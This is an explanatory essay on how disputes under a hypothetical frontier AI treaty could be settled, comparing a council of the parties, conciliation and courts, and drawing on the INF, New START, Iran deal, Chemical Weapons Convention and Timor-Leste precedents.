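# Settling disputes under a multilateral AI agreement: councils, conciliation, courts and constitutional limits

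## How treaty disputes are settled, and what a frontier AI agreement would require

A frontier AI agreement is a treaty, so far hypothetical, under which states would limit or supervise the training or deployment of the most capable AI systems. States that joined one would eventually disagree over questions such as what a clause means, whether a company in another country trained a model above the limit, or whether a national constitution lets a government do what it promised. The main options for settling these disputes are a council of the parties (government representatives who run the treaty and may rule on compliance), a neutral commission that proposes terms, and a court or tribunal whose decision is binding.

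As of October 2026, no treaty that caps frontier training appears to be in force. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI among existing efforts, many of which rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. In September 2026, Axios reported a plan for talks between the United States and China (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and MercoPress reported voluntary safety promises by six technology companies (*Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*). How disputes under a binding cap would go must therefore be inferred from drafts and from the record of other treaties.

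### No court without consent

An international court or tribunal can hear a dispute between states only if all the parties have validly consented, whereas a domestic court does not need the defendant's permission. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC, 2023) describes this as a major difference between the two systems. A state may also turn down mediation or conciliation unless it has already bound itself to use them, as the UN Office of Legal Affairs (2018) explained. But states must still seek a settlement early and in good faith.

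The UN's principal court is the International Court of Justice in The Hague, which hears cases only between states. Its handbook describes the main ways a state can consent to its jurisdiction (International Court of Justice, 2019). Two states can sign a special agreement to submit one existing dispute to the Court. A state can also file a standing declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in disputes with any other state that has filed one. In December 2018 there were 73 such declarations, 55 of them with conditions that excluded certain subjects or periods. Fifteen other states had withdrawn theirs, nine of them after another state had sued them. A state can also join a treaty with a compromissory clause, an article in which the parties agree in advance to send disputes to a named court or tribunal. The Court estimated that around 400 treaties in force gave it jurisdiction in this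 way. About a third of the 148 cases it had received came by each route.

For a frontier AI agreement the compromissory clause matters most, because states would consent to it on joining, before anyone knew which of them would be accused of a breach. Some clauses let a state go straight to the Court, and others only after different methods have failed. Some let a state exempt itself from the clause by making a reservation when it joins. Without the clause, a state that wanted to sue over a breach would have to find the other state's consent elsewhere. The UN Security Council can recommend that the parties go to the Court, but in the *Corfu Channel* case the Court did not regard such a recommendation as enough to give it jurisdiction.

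### The methods, by how much control the parties give up

The usual list of methods for settling disputes comes from Article 33 of the UN Charter, which applies to disputes likely to endanger international peace. The list ends by allowing the parties "other peaceful means of their own choice", which leaves room for a council of the parties.

In negotiation, only the disputing states take part, and they control the process throughout. According to the UN Office of Legal Affairs' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992), negotiation solves the majority of disputes, and many treaties allow third-party methods only after it has failed. Talks inside an international body can count as negotiation. In the *South West Africa* cases of 1962, the International Court of Justice saw no reason why states should go through the formality of direct talks with an opponent they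 had already negotiated with collectively in an organisation. A debate in a council of the parties might therefore satisfy a clause that requires negotiation first, unless the treaty ruled this out.

A third party who offers good offices tries to get the states talking again, and carries messages between them if they will not meet. Switzerland offered good offices in the Franco-Algerian conflict of 1960–62, and the Soviet Union offered them to India and Pakistan in 1965. A mediator also puts forward proposals, though in practice the two roles overlap. In both, all the disputing states must accept the third party, but none has to accept its advice. Mediation can also follow a binding decision that failed to end a dispute. In 1979 Chile and Argentina accepted Cardinal Antonio Samoré as mediator in their dispute over how to implement the Beagle Channel award of 1977.

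Inquiry usually only establishes the facts of a dispute. A commission hears witnesses and experts, reads documents and, if the parties consent, visits the site. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, its report is limited to the facts, and the parties decide what to do about them. States can agree to give a commission's conclusions more force. Under a special procedure in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, the findings of fact are conclusive unless the parties agree otherwise, and in the *Tiger* case the parties agreed beforehand to be bound by the commission's recommendations. Members are chosen to suit the subject. The UN Office of Legal Affairs notes that the Hague commissions investigated naval incidents, so most of their members were senior naval officers, who sat with jurists. A commission on a disputed training run would presumably need chip engineers.

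Conciliation combines inquiry with mediation. A neutral commission examines the whole dispute, including the legal claims, and proposes terms that the parties are free to reject. Under some treaties conciliation is compulsory, meaning one party can start it without the other's agreement, but the result is still not binding.

In arbitration, the parties give up control of the outcome. A tribunal set up for the one dispute delivers a binding decision. The parties have a say in its procedure and usually choose its members, and they pay for it. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (FDFA, 2014) calls arbitration flexible and time-efficient but costly. Switzerland and six other governments wrote the handbook to promote the Court, so the comparison is not neutral.

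Adjudication, a binding decision by a standing court, gives the parties the least control. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the 15 judges of the International Court of Justice for nine-year terms. The Court can order provisional measures to protect the parties' rights until it decides the case. Its judgments cannot be appealed, and if a state fails to comply, the other side can take the matter to the Security Council. The parties keep some influence, since they can ask for a smaller chamber, and a state without a judge of its nationality on the Court may appoint one for the case.

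### Good faith and breach

Most treaty duties never come before any of these bodies because states perform them. The underlying rule is Article 26 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), under which a treaty in force binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith. Good faith would matter for a cap on training, because a state could comply with the cap's wording while defeating its purpose. A government would struggle to claim good faith if it let a developer split one huge training run into several declared runs, each just under the limit.

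Article 60 deals with serious violations. A "material breach" is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. When one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others have these options:

- Acting unanimously, they may suspend or terminate the treaty, either in their relations with the defaulting state or altogether.
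- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
- Any other party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of every party.

Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example for the last option, and a cap on frontier training looks much like one, since each state holds back because the others do. If that is right, a single state that caught another cheating could lawfully stop observing the cap towards everyone. This would be lawful only if the other state had in fact cheated, but Article 60 itself does not assign anyone to check, so a mistaken accusation could cause the treaty to collapse.

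The definition of material breach also depends on the importance of the provision and contains no test for the size of the violation. A training run one per cent over the limit could therefore count as a material breach, because the limit is probably the agreement's most essential provision. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of US foreign relations law (1987) counts only a "significant" violation as material, but other lawyers dispute that reading. Drafters can avoid the argument by writing their own rules on breach into the treaty, which Article 60 leaves intact. For instance, they could require a body to find a breach before any party suspends any part of the treaty.

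### What the drafts would require of states

Proposals differ in ambition, but the same duties keep coming up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a full treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Scholefield and colleagues survey the milder proposals and add one of their own. Between them, these works contain the following duties:

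- Keep training under a limit. A training threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), above which a treaty bans or supervises training. The thresholds in the proposals under review run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban new runs above 10²⁴ and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. For scale, they put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴.
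- Declare the chips. States would locate the AI chips already on their territory, partly through mandatory reporting, and track new ones as they leave the factory.
- Put the chips where others can watch them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) outside a monitored facility. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.
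- Restrict research. The bans would cover work that advances AI towards superintelligence, such as better training algorithms, and work that would undermine verification. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this.
- Admit inspectors and auditors. This includes challenge inspections, which take place at short notice at a site that another party suspects. Scholefield and colleagues would have auditors examine a developer's models, information security and governance.
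- Stop when told to. Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. In many proposals the results of such tests also determine whether a developer may deploy a model.

The limits would also change over time. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed limit on computation would permit increasingly capable models. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and some researchers want it revised every couple of months. A state could therefore end up in a dispute over a limit set after it ratified the treaty.

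### Four kinds of dispute

The predecessor of the International Court of Justice defined a dispute as, among other things, "a disagreement on a question of law or fact". The likely disagreements under a frontier AI agreement fall into four kinds, which require rather different skills from whoever decides them.

Some disputes would be about what a term means. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts already disagree on whether a compute threshold should count only pre-training (the first, general phase of training) or also later enhancement and the computation used when people run the model. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²³ FLOP on pre-training and another 3 × 10²³ on later training. Under a cap of 10²⁴, the project is legal if only pre-training counts, but 20 per cent over the limit if both phases do. Two governments could agree on these figures and still disagree on whether the project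 is legal. An inspector could not settle that, so they would need an authoritative reading of the text.

In disputes about what happened, by contrast, the treaty may be clear, and the question is whether the chips in a certain building trained a new model or only ran an old one, or whether a government declared all the chips it had. Those questions can be answered definitively, given access. A dispute over an order to pause would be harder to settle, because the fact at issue might be whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science, in which changing the wording of the prompts can significantly alter the results. Two competent laboratories could therefore test the same model and disagree.

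A response to a breach can start another dispute. One party suspends its duties under Article 60, blocks chip exports, or takes a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use, within limits, to make another state stop a breach. The accused state then claims that the response is the real violation. Whoever settles the dispute must decide whether there was a breach, and then whether the response went too far. The stakes could be very high, since the plan by Scher and colleagues includes disrupting the development of superintelligence elsewhere if sanctions and other pressure are not enough.

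Lastly, a government may accept what the treaty means but argue that its constitution prevents it from complying, for example because inspectors need a warrant to enter a private laboratory, or because a ban on publishing research violates free speech. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not use its internal law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty, but a domestic judge may still stop the inspection. The other parties would then have no way to find out what was in the laboratory.

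## The case for leaving disputes to a council of the parties

The first argument for a council of the parties concerns secret evidence. A government that suspects another of hiding a data centre has probably learned of it from satellites, intercepted messages or an informant. Intelligence services usually share such material on condition that recipients get the collecting service's permission before passing it on, and Scher and colleagues point out that this condition can keep it even from oversight bodies. A government might show the material privately to a few other governments, but it would be much less willing to file it with a court, where the accused state's lawyers would expect to read it.

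A ruling also has little effect unless the most powerful governments support it, because only governments can impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or shut down a data centre. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China the first seats on their council because they think no agreement could work without both. They also concede that no agreement can stop a party from doing what it believes its own security requires. If that is right, a judgment that Washington or Beijing rejected would not settle the dispute, and the two might as well argue in a council, where they can also negotiate a deal.

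A council can meet within days and, unlike a court, can change the rule that caused the dispute. Take the developer whose project is over the limit only if its 3 × 10²³ FLOP of later training count. The draft by Scher and colleagues settles that case because it sets a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for later training. But if the developer divided the later training into four runs of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP each, lawyers could argue about whether that is one run or four. A court would have to work with the existing words, while the council could rewrite the definition. Under Article XIV of the draft, an amendment takes effect for every party as soon as the council's members agree on it. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could act alone to change the thresholds for thirty days. The new wording would settle only future cases, though, so somebody would still have to decide whether the four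 runs broke the old rule.

### How a dispute would run under the draft by Scher and colleagues

The draft creates an Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China and can expand, and a Coalition Technical Body, which does the monitoring. The council appoints the Director-General who leads the technical body, and can recall them. The council's "proactive" decisions need consensus, and each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

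Article XI sets out the procedure for disputes:

1. A party notifies the state it is worried about and informs the Director-General and the council. The complaint can concern an ambiguous situation, a possible breach, or another state's misuse of force under the agreement.
2. The accused state acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within 5 days.
3. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining party may ask the council for help in "adjudicating and clarifying" it. The council hands over relevant information that it holds. It may have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The complaining party may also request a challenge inspection.
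4. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take Protective Actions, which include military force.

Scher and colleagues hope that the procedure is quick enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they act on their own. But Article XI sets deadlines only for the accused state. It sets none for the council's decisions, so the procedure could take a week or a year.

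The text of the article gives the International Court of Justice no role, and only the commentary mentions it. There, Scher and colleagues explain that they borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty banning those weapons, and that it encourages parties to take suitable cases to the Court. But Article XIV of the Convention allows referral only "by mutual consent". The commentary also suggests that the council could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council, so neither would have much to fear from it.

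### Who could block an inspection

Under Article X of the draft, any party may request a challenge inspection on credible information about dangerous AI activities. The inspection goes ahead only if the council approves it by consensus, and no provision excludes the accused state from that decision. On a plain reading, China and the United States could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory. The general consensus rule probably applies to findings of violation too, in which case each could also block a ruling against itself.

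If the council approves, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. During that time other parties may watch the site, and a party's officials may search people and vehicles that leave it. The accused state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. This gives the accused another chance to obstruct, although the technical body would keep lists of agreed inspectors to prevent it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. A state outside the council is much more exposed than either member because it has no vote. If Washington and Beijing agreed to inspect a laboratory in India, India would have to open it within a day.

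Scher and colleagues present this procedure as modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They quote the sentence that gives each party a right to request an inspection, but their voting rule is close to the reverse of the original. Under the convention's Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection goes ahead unless the executive council stops it. The requesting state sends its request to the council and the Director-General at the same time, and the Director-General checks the paperwork and starts preparing. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The council may discuss the case throughout, but its discussions must not delay the team.

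The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request, on the ground that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. After the inspection team reports, the council considers whether a breach occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the council may consider making it pay some of the costs.

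No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Syria was the obvious candidate. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites researchers who counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the Syrian government. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, still prepares for challenge inspections, and member states have asked its staff to improve their readiness (OPCW, 2025).

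States probably hold back because a request can reveal what their intelligence services know, and because an inspection that finds nothing gives the accused state a public victory. They also have an alternative in the OPCW's investigations of alleged use, which can deploy in under 24 hours (International Peace Institute, 2017). But those investigations require an attack. An illegal training run leaves no victims or contaminated soil to examine, so a frontier AI agreement would depend more on inspections of suspected sites than the chemical treaty has. And since nobody has used the Convention's stop vote, its advantage over the consensus rule is untested.

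Scher and colleagues partly answer the problem of the veto. Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body must also pass all its information, unfiltered, to both governments. Neither government would therefore need a challenge inspection to see inside the other's declared facilities. The veto would still matter at undeclared sites, where a government that meant to cheat would presumably train its model.

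### Acting without a ruling: Protective Actions and countermeasures

Article XII of the draft covers what a party may do when talks fail. If there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, a party may take Protective Actions. These can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and parties should use them as a last resort. Outside emergencies, the acting state should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. Protective Actions can also target states that never joined the agreement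 or have left it.

The acting state does not need the council's permission, but the council reviews each action and can penalise it like any other violation if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. If the United States or China had carried out the strike, however, the consensus rule would presumably let that country block the finding. Under the draft, both governments must therefore agree before inspectors can be sent to a suspected Chinese or American data centre, but a single government can bomb it if that government judges that the evidence is credible and that nothing else will work.

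This might be intended as a deterrent, since a state that vetoes an inspection knows what could come next. It would also make a mistake more likely. If the accused state refuses because the building holds military secrets, the accuser cannot easily distinguish that from a refusal meant to hide a violation, and it has lost the simplest way to find out.

The draft also has a legal problem because it relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and lawyers dispute how far a state may strike before an attack begins. States outside the agreement have not consented to such strikes. Members might have consented in advance by joining, but under Article 103 their Charter duties prevail over their duties under any other treaty.

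Milder responses have a firmer basis. A government that simply stops selling chips to another usually breaks no duty and needs no excuse. If it has promised by treaty to supply them, it can still withhold them as a countermeasure. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, set out the conditions in its articles on state responsibility (2001):

- The measure must aim to make the other state comply, so it cannot be a punishment, and as far as possible the state taking it must be able to reverse it.
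- It must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve the threat or use of force.
- The injured state must first call on the other to stop, give notice of the measure and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights.

A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If it was wrong about the breach, it has itself broken the law.

The choice between a council and a court affects when a state must suspend its countermeasures. Under Article 52 of the Commission's text, it must do so once the breach has stopped and the dispute is pending before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions. The Commission's commentary adds that political organs such as the Security Council do not count. A council of the parties would probably not count either, so an accuser could continue its countermeasures while the council considered the dispute, even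 after the breach had ended. Some governments would regard that as a strength of the council model, but the accused state would lose a protection it would have in court, unless the treaty provided it.

### Two clauses that leave more to the parties

Other AI texts contain less procedure. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and dealt with disputes in a single sentence, Article XII. The parties concerned "shall consult together" to try to settle the dispute by negotiation, or by other peaceful means of their choice under Article 33 of the UN Charter. The wording is close to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention but omits the Convention's references to treaty bodies and to the International Court of Justice. The article sets no deadline and gives no one the power to rule on a dispute.

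Under Miotti's proposal, the parties would negotiate in good faith to create an enforcement agency. Until then, they would report anyone suspected of developing highly dangerous systems to the Security Council. A clause like this is easy to sign because it commits states to very little. But it would give two parties that disagreed about a training run little more than they have without a treaty, since the UN Charter already obliges them to seek a peaceful settlement.

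The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024 is a little more developed. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about what the convention means or how it applies must try to settle the matter peacefully. They can negotiate, choose another method, or take the dispute to the Conference of the Parties, which is made up of representatives of all the parties. The Conference's tasks include making specific recommendations on how to interpret the convention and, where necessary, helping with the "friendly settlement" of disputes, but it cannot impose a decision. A state with a grievance cannot insist on a meeting either. The Secretary General convenes the Conference when he thinks it necessary, and must do so only if a majority of the parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asks.

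The convention is not yet in force as of October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. It will enter into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so all three of those ratifications are still needed.

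Even in force, the treaty would govern little frontier training. Its scope article, as published by the Council of Europe (2024), leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also mostly leaves out research on systems not yet made available for use, an exclusion that would cover most training runs. Article 29 mainly shows what a large group of governments was prepared to accept in a treaty about AI and human rights. They might want stronger provisions where a rival's cheating could threaten their security, or they might be even less willing to let others interfere.

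### What happened when parties accused each other

The closest precedent for a council of two is the Special Verification Commission of the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under Article XIII, either side could call a meeting to resolve a compliance question, but the Commission could do nothing unless both agreed. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001.

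In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The Commission met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in December 2017. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but gave its maximum range as 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it put the missile on display near Moscow, and the United States objected that nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at it. Russia's main complaint was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

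The two sides disagreed mainly about a fact, whether the 9M729 could fly more than 500 kilometres, and five years of public argument did not settle it. A court without access to flight data might well have failed too. The episode is at least as much evidence against treaties without working inspections as it is against councils. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for inspections, but a member that vetoed one at an undeclared site would leave the other member in much the same position as the United States was in over the 9M729.

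New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had working inspections, with more than 300 carried out before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission was due to meet at least twice a year to discuss compliance and practical problems, and for a decade it generally did. The two governments kept up the inspections and meetings after Russia annexed Crimea and throughout the dispute over the 9M729 missile, which is good evidence that a commission can handle routine disagreements between rivals.

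It failed when Russia stopped taking part. In August 2022 Russia barred inspections, and in November it called off a session of the Commission in Cairo shortly before it was due to start. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023. A month later President Putin suspended Russia's participation, which the United States called legally invalid. In June 2023 the United States announced countermeasures. It stopped sending most notifications about its missiles and launchers, withheld data from missile tests and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It gave Russia notice and offered to reverse the measures if Russia returned to compliance, much as the International Law Commission's rules require. Russia did not, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

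The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had a more elaborate procedure. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. A Joint Commission of eight members (Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the EU) dealt with complaints under paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal:

1. The Joint Commission had 15 days to resolve a complaint, unless its members agreed on an extension.
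2. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days. Either side could also request a non-binding opinion, within 15 days, from a board of three, of whom one had to be independent.
3. The Joint Commission had up to 5 days to consider the board's opinion.
4. A complainant that was still dissatisfied, and that considered the breach significant, could stop performing its own duties or notify the Security Council.
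5. The old UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

The last step reversed the usual effect of a veto. A permanent member can normally use its veto to protect an ally from sanctions, but under this deal a veto could only block the resolution that would have kept the sanctions off. The deal also prevented Iran from blocking decisions about inspections, even with the support of Russia and China. If Iran and the UN's nuclear inspectors could not agree on access to a suspected site within 14 days, five of the eight members could decide what Iran had to do. The whole process took at most 24 days.

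Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, and the sanctions returned on schedule at the end of the month. Iran, Russia and China called this legally void, arguing that the three governments had breached the deal themselves and had not properly completed the earlier steps. The three governments replied that they had begun the procedure in January 2020 and had met its requirements. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The United States had tried to use the same procedure in 2020, two years after it left the deal, and most members of the Security Council refused to recognise its right to do so. Well-designed voting rules can therefore prevent a state's protector from vetoing action against it, but here they left the legal question open, and some large states treated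 the sanctions as if they did not exist.

Under the chemical weapons treaty, a council has ruled against a party. In July 2020 the treaty's executive council found, as HSToday reported, that Syria's use of chemical weapons showed it had not declared and destroyed its whole arsenal. The council demanded that Syria cooperate with investigators. Russia, China and Iran voted against the decision, but it did not require consensus. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the full conference of parties took away its vote. The council seems to have been right about the arsenal. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that its inspectors had found dozens of undeclared munitions, as AFP reported in *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The Syrian authorities supported the inspectors, but by then rebels had overthrown the government that the council had accused.

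### The objection that parties judge their own case

Critics of this model object that a council lets states judge their own disputes. The predecessor of the International Court of Justice addressed this problem in 1925, when the Council of the League of Nations had to settle the border between Turkey and Iraq by a unanimous vote. Turkey and Britain, which administered Iraq, were both parties to the dispute. The court advised that neither country's vote should count towards unanimity, because no one can be judge in his own suit.

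A frontier AI agreement could adopt the same rule, but it would not work in a council of two. Excluding the accused would leave only the accuser, who also has a stake in the result, so the council would need neutral members. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule requires the votes of three-quarters of all members but bars two of them from voting. A council with fewer than eight members could therefore never stop an abusive request, and in a council of exactly eight, all six neutral members would have to agree. Scher and colleagues allow for more members, but they want to keep the number small so that the council can act quickly.

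Defenders of the council can reply that an outside judge would not solve this problem. Russia defeated New START's commission without a vote, by staying away, and it could have ignored a judgment just as easily. On this view, governments are protected from a partisan council by what they can find out and do for themselves, which is why Scher and colleagues give the United States and China separate verification efforts. The reply is fairly convincing for disputes between those two countries, because each could punish the other for a breach.

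The case is weaker for other countries. A country outside the council would be judged by two governments whose companies may compete with its laboratories, and which could amend the treaty without its vote. It could attend the council's discussions only if invited. To leave the treaty, it would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that time, surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

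## The case for conciliation

A government that does not trust a council of its rivals may not trust a court either. Supporters of conciliation argue that it might still talk to a neutral commission, because it can reject anything the commission proposes. The worst it faces in conciliation is an embarrassing report, whereas a state that loses in court must comply with the judgment or openly defy it.

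A commission can also meet each side separately. Suppose the United States suspects that a Chinese data centre hosted an undeclared training run, and China replies that the building is used for military work. Conciliators could study American intelligence in one room and Chinese chip records in another, and pass on only what each government agreed to release. Both might still refuse to show anything important, but conciliation requires less of them than a court would.

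Conciliators can also propose terms that a judge has no power to order. In the earlier example, the developer's project is over the cap only if its later training counts. A court would have to decide whether it does. A commission could suggest that the developer keep the model but open it to inspectors, and that all parties start counting later training next year. Neither government would have to admit that it had misread the treaty.

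### The procedure

Two treaties contain the best-known rules on conciliation. One is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which has an annex setting out conciliation for disputes over whether a state may suspend a treaty, end it or declare it invalid. This includes suspension for material breach under Article 60. If one party suspended a frontier AI agreement because another had allegedly cheated, the accused state could take the accuser to conciliation, provided both had joined the Vienna Convention and accepted its conciliation rules.

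Annex V of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention has similar rules. Its first half, *Conciliation Procedure Pursuant to Section 1 of Part XV*, is for disputes that both sides want to conciliate. The second half adapts the procedure to disputes where only one side does.

| | Vienna Convention | Law of the Sea Convention (compulsory conciliation of sea boundaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Either side, if 12 months have passed since a party objected to the suspension or termination | Either side, if negotiations have failed for a reasonable time |
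| First four conciliators | Each side picks two within 60 days, one of them a foreigner | The side that starts names two in its notice, and the other has 21 days to name two; at most one of each pair may be a national |
| Chair | The four choose a fifth from a UN list within 60 days | The four choose a fifth from a UN list within 30 days |
| If a side fails to appoint | The UN Secretary-General fills the seat | The Secretary-General fills the seat if the other side asks |
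| If a side stays away | No express rule | The commission carries on without it |
| Time limit | 12 months from the commission's formation | 12 months from the commission's formation |
| Effect of the report | Not binding | Not binding, but the parties must negotiate on the basis of it |
| Who pays | The United Nations | The parties |

Compulsory conciliation requires little of states. A state has a duty to submit to the proceedings, but if it doesn't take part, the commission reports without hearing its side. Under Annex V, the commission's only binding decision is whether it has competence, or authority, to deal with the dispute. The process ends when the parties settle, when they accept the report or one of them rejects it, or three months after they receive it.

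Governments adopted compulsory conciliation as a compromise, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Report and Recommendations of the Compulsory Conciliation Commission between Timor-Leste and Australia* (2018). In 1974 a group of states that included Australia and the United States proposed letting governments keep disputes over sea boundaries away from judges. An early draft of the Law of the Sea Convention allowed this only for governments that accepted another binding procedure. Some states objected to any binding procedure for boundaries, while others objected to any exemption. In 1979 the chairman of the negotiating group concluded that only compulsory conciliation had a realistic chance, and negotiators added it to the text the following year. The negotiators of a frontier AI agreement could well split in the same way over military data centres.

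Some states refuse even compulsory conciliation. The United Nations lists 116 parties to the Vienna Convention, but the United States, which signed in 1970, has never ratified it. China joined in 1997 with a reservation to Article 66, which makes the conciliation compulsory. Cuba rejected conciliation and any other procedure that one party can start without the other's consent, and Armenia insists on the consent of all parties in each case.

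Finland attached a penalty to such refusals by declaring that, if a state opts out of the procedure, Finland will not be bound towards that state by the rules on ending and suspending treaties that the procedure was meant to cover. A frontier AI agreement could include a similar rule, under which a state that refused to let a commission examine its accusations would lose the right to suspend the agreement because of them.

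### Timor-Leste and Australia

The best evidence for conciliation comes from the Timor Sea, where large gas fields lie between Timor-Leste and Australia. In March 2002, two months before Timor-Leste became independent, Australia excluded disputes over sea boundaries from the courts and tribunals available under the Law of the Sea Convention. A 2006 treaty between the two countries then put boundary claims on hold. Timor-Leste came to regard that treaty as void because it believed Australia had spied on its negotiators. It started two arbitrations under an older treaty, and in April 2016 it also began the first compulsory conciliation under the Convention. The conciliation commission later observed that Timor-Leste had done this as much because it lacked other options as because it believed conciliation would work.

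Each government appointed two conciliators, and Peter Taksøe-Jensen, a Danish ambassador, became chairman on 25 June. Two days later Australia challenged the commission's competence. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Conciliation Commission Publishes Decision on Competence* (2016), Australia argued that the two governments had agreed in letters of 2003 to negotiate the boundary, and that the 2006 treaty ruled out every other procedure. The commission rejected both arguments. It held that the letters were not legally binding and so could not displace a treaty. The 2006 treaty was binding, but it offered no other way of settling the boundary and was an agreement to leave it unsettled. Australia also complained that Timor-Leste had broken the 2006 treaty by starting the conciliation, but the commission left that question for another forum.

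Phan (2016) pointed out in *The Precedent Setting Timor Leste and Australia UNCLOS Case* that the ruling was unanimous and came within a month of the hearing. The commission also held that its twelve-month period began on the date of the ruling, 19 September 2016, so Australia's challenge had not used up any of that time. The commission thought Australia would never have engaged properly while its objections were unresolved.

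The commission then tried to make the process feel as little like a lawsuit as possible. It met the delegations separately, away from The Hague, and kept no formal record. Its rules barred the conciliators from acting as arbitrators, lawyers or witnesses in any later case about the dispute. Neither government could use in court what the other had told the commission, and each controlled what happened to its own documents. Much of the work was done through phone calls, text messages and late-night conversations.

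In October 2016 the commission proposed a set of confidence-building steps, which included the following:

- Timor-Leste would withdraw its two arbitrations.
- The 2006 treaty would end, either by agreement or on Timor-Leste's notice. Australia chose not to end it jointly but accepted Timor-Leste's right to do so.
- Australia would remove an area claimed by Timor-Leste from its latest offer of oil and gas exploration sites.
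- Both governments would commit in writing to negotiating a permanent boundary, and would set out their positions in at most 30 pages, with coordinates.
- Senior members of each delegation would provide positive comments about the other side for a press release.

By April 2017 the two governments had done all this. The commission thought it mattered that each had given up leverage it had been keeping in case the conciliation failed.

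By March 2017 the commission had also decided that more legal argument would only harden the two positions. It gave both governments its own paper with a sketch map of a possible boundary, and expected them to dislike it. In June Australia authorised its delegation to negotiate on that basis. In late July the chairman and another conciliator met the president, the prime minister and the chief negotiator, Xanana Gusmão, in Timor-Leste. The leaders listed the terms they could accept. The commission built these into a package, which both governments accepted in Copenhagen at the end of August.

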